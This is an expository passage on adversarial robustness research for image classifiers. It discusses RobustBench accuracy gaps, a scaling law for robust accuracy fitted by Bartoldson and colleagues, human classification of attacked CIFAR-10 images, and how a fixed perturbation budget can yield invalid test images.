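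The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks has narrowed, though unevenly. Robust CIFAR-10 networks averaged 84.6% clean accuracy among those published in 2020, 93.2% in 2023, and 91.4% in 2024. The best ordinary accuracy stayed at 99.5%, so the gap shrank from about 15 points in 2020 to 8 in 2024. On ImageNet, it shrank from 25 points in 2019 to just under 14 in 2024. These yearly figures use the best ordinary network of any architecture, so better architectures for robust networks may explain part of the improvement.

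### Why the comparison can't isolate adversarial training

Comparing robust and ordinary networks of the same architecture controls only for architecture, although Bunzel describes it as isolating the effect of adversarial training. A robust network may have learned from 50 million generated images and its ordinary counterpart from the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. If the extra images would also have helped the ordinary network, the measured gap understates how much adversarial training reduces performance. The two networks may also differ in training time, data augmentation and weight averaging.

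The reference accuracies are also uncertain. *VanillaBench* reports 96.0% accuracy for the ordinary version of WideResNet-28-10, a common architecture, while the one on RobustBench has 94.78%. Using the RobustBench figure would reduce the gap by 1.2 points for every network of that type.

Not all of the 98 networks are examples of successful adversarial training. Four have a robust accuracy below 2%. The least accurate on clean images, at 44.73%, is a small five-layer network trained for provable robustness. The average gap fairly describes the networks that researchers have published as robust, but it doesn't measure the effect of a single training method.

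Differences in network width also complicate comparisons between robust methods. MMA training, which tries to widen the input margin directly, has a robust accuracy of 41.44% on RobustBench, below the 44.04% of standard PGD training. But the MMA network is much narrower than the PGD one, so these figures don't show that widening the margin directly is less effective.

Published networks are also a selected group, because researchers usually submit a network for its high robust accuracy and choose training settings that raise it. Someone who cared more about clean accuracy might choose other settings for the same method. To measure the effect of adversarial training itself, a researcher would have to train one architecture twice on the same images and change only the perturbations. Several of the training experiments did this, but on a much smaller range of networks.

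Clean accuracy also measures performance only on images from the same source as the training data. Croce and colleagues give an example using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog in a standard set of corruptions. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. The researchers add that adversarial training does help on average across all the corruptions in the set. The fog result agrees with the earlier finding by Yin and colleagues.

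### A scaling law for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues studied progress in a more controlled way. They used the same method to train eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generators of different quality, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match.

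They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. With $P$ parameters, $N$ training images and an FID of $F$, it is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{P^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{N^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower, although better images can. The loss is that of TRADES, and a straight line converts it to accuracy:

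$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The fit used four of the generators, and it also predicted the loss accurately for two others.

The formula can be checked against the best network in the study, which has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, some of them repeated. For the best generator, with $F = 1.65$, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which sum to 0.695 and correspond to an accuracy of about 74%. The network actually reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, compared with the previous record of 71.07%.

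Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier networks were too large and trained on too few images. Using the same computation as an earlier 267-million-parameter network, they trained a 79-million-parameter one and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. According to the formula, network size and training-set size should grow at about the same rate when the generated images are good.

Most of the remaining loss is in the floor. The formula gives a robust accuracy of about 84% with unlimited parameters and unlimited images from the best generator, and about 90% if the generator is perfect. Ten times as much computation removes only about a quarter of the loss above the floor.

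The researchers estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. By their formula, the best use of this computation would be a network of about 3 trillion parameters and a training set of about 45 trillion images. Its predicted accuracy is about 89%, so the estimate describes a network that comes close to human performance but does not reach it.

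### What the extrapolation assumes

The largest training run in the study took a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the estimate assumes that the formula still holds when computation grows by a factor of nearly a billion. It also assumes that the linear relationship between loss and accuracy holds up to 90% accuracy, although no network in the study got much beyond 74%.

The plateau at 90% also assumes a generator with an FID of zero, which doesn't exist. Bartoldson and colleagues inferred this limit from generators with FIDs of 1.65 and above. Their formula fitted poorly when they included the worst generator, so they tried a second formula that could fit all seven generators. Its floor with a perfect generator was 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the plateau to about 87% if the same straight line is used.

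The constants come from one family of architectures, one training method and one dataset. The study is good evidence that scaling up the current method won't solve the problem with any realistic amount of compute. It doesn't show that a different method would have the same limit, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for better algorithms and architectures.

### People and attacked images

To find out why there might be a limit, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team classify the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Each person chose one of the ten classes for every attacked image, without a time limit, and rated their confidence as low or high. They then did the same for the unaltered versions. The language model GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

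The participants classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy was on average 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. If people classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

This figure is close to the predicted plateau of 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that both have the same cause. The agreement is suggestive, but it partly depends on the choice of formula, and the human score comes from only three colleagues who know the dataset. That score also doesn't measure human robustness in the sense used for networks, because the attack had full access to the network's weights and was designed to mislead the network. An attack aimed at a particular person might cause more errors.

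According to Bartoldson and colleagues, in 2018 Elsayed and others showed people images that they had perturbed to fool ordinary convolutional networks. People were less accurate when the images appeared only briefly and they had to answer quickly. When people had enough time, the small perturbations generally didn't affect their answers. The result may therefore be better evidence about hurried perception than about whether the attack changed what the images show.

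Gaziv and colleagues reported a stronger effect in 2023. They added small ℓ2 perturbations, of a size researchers often describe as unnoticeable, to ImageNet photographs. These perturbations misled people too, and more easily when the attacked network had been adversarially trained. Extra time didn't always help people find the right class.

The difference between ordinary and robust networks fits Ilyas and colleagues' account. If a robust network largely ignores non-robust features, an attacker has to change shapes and textures that people also rely on. Attacks on more robust networks should then produce more images that confuse people, so a test based on such attacks becomes less fair as networks improve.

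### When an attacked image no longer fits its label

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid, which is 7.3% of the whole test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants chose the same wrong class as the network. One attacked image of a horse, for example, looks like a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

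A test with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can therefore count a reasonable answer as an error. A network that calls the altered horse a dog is marked wrong even though it agrees with people. This also qualifies Yang and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are much more than twice this budget apart, because an image can lose its recognizable class without coming near a real image of another class.

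The same problem can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show that the weaker PGD attack used in training turns the horse into something that could be a horse or a dog, while its label remains "horse". They don't measure how often this happens or how much it reduces accuracy, but it may contribute to robust overfitting.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark. This raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. However, the fixed list of removed images comes from attacking one network, and an attack on another might make different images invalid. The researchers would prefer attacks that can only produce valid images, but defining such attacks requires a measure of what people recognize, which no simple norm provides.

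Despite these faults, a fixed budget is still useful as a minimum test. With all the invalid images removed, the best network still misclassified 1,902 attacked images, about a fifth of those remaining, and the budget's faults don't explain these errors. The invalid images made up 28% of the network's errors, so they distort its score but don't account for most of the errors. They would matter much more for a network with a robust accuracy near 90%.

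Croce and colleagues defend research on norm-bounded perturbations by pointing to its uses in security, in transfer to new tasks, in making networks easier to interpret, and in improving clean accuracy, as AdvProp and FreeLB did. These uses don't require the perturbation budget to match human perception exactly. However, a high leaderboard score is evidence of resistance to one precisely defined kind of change, and an attacker outside the benchmark can choose another.
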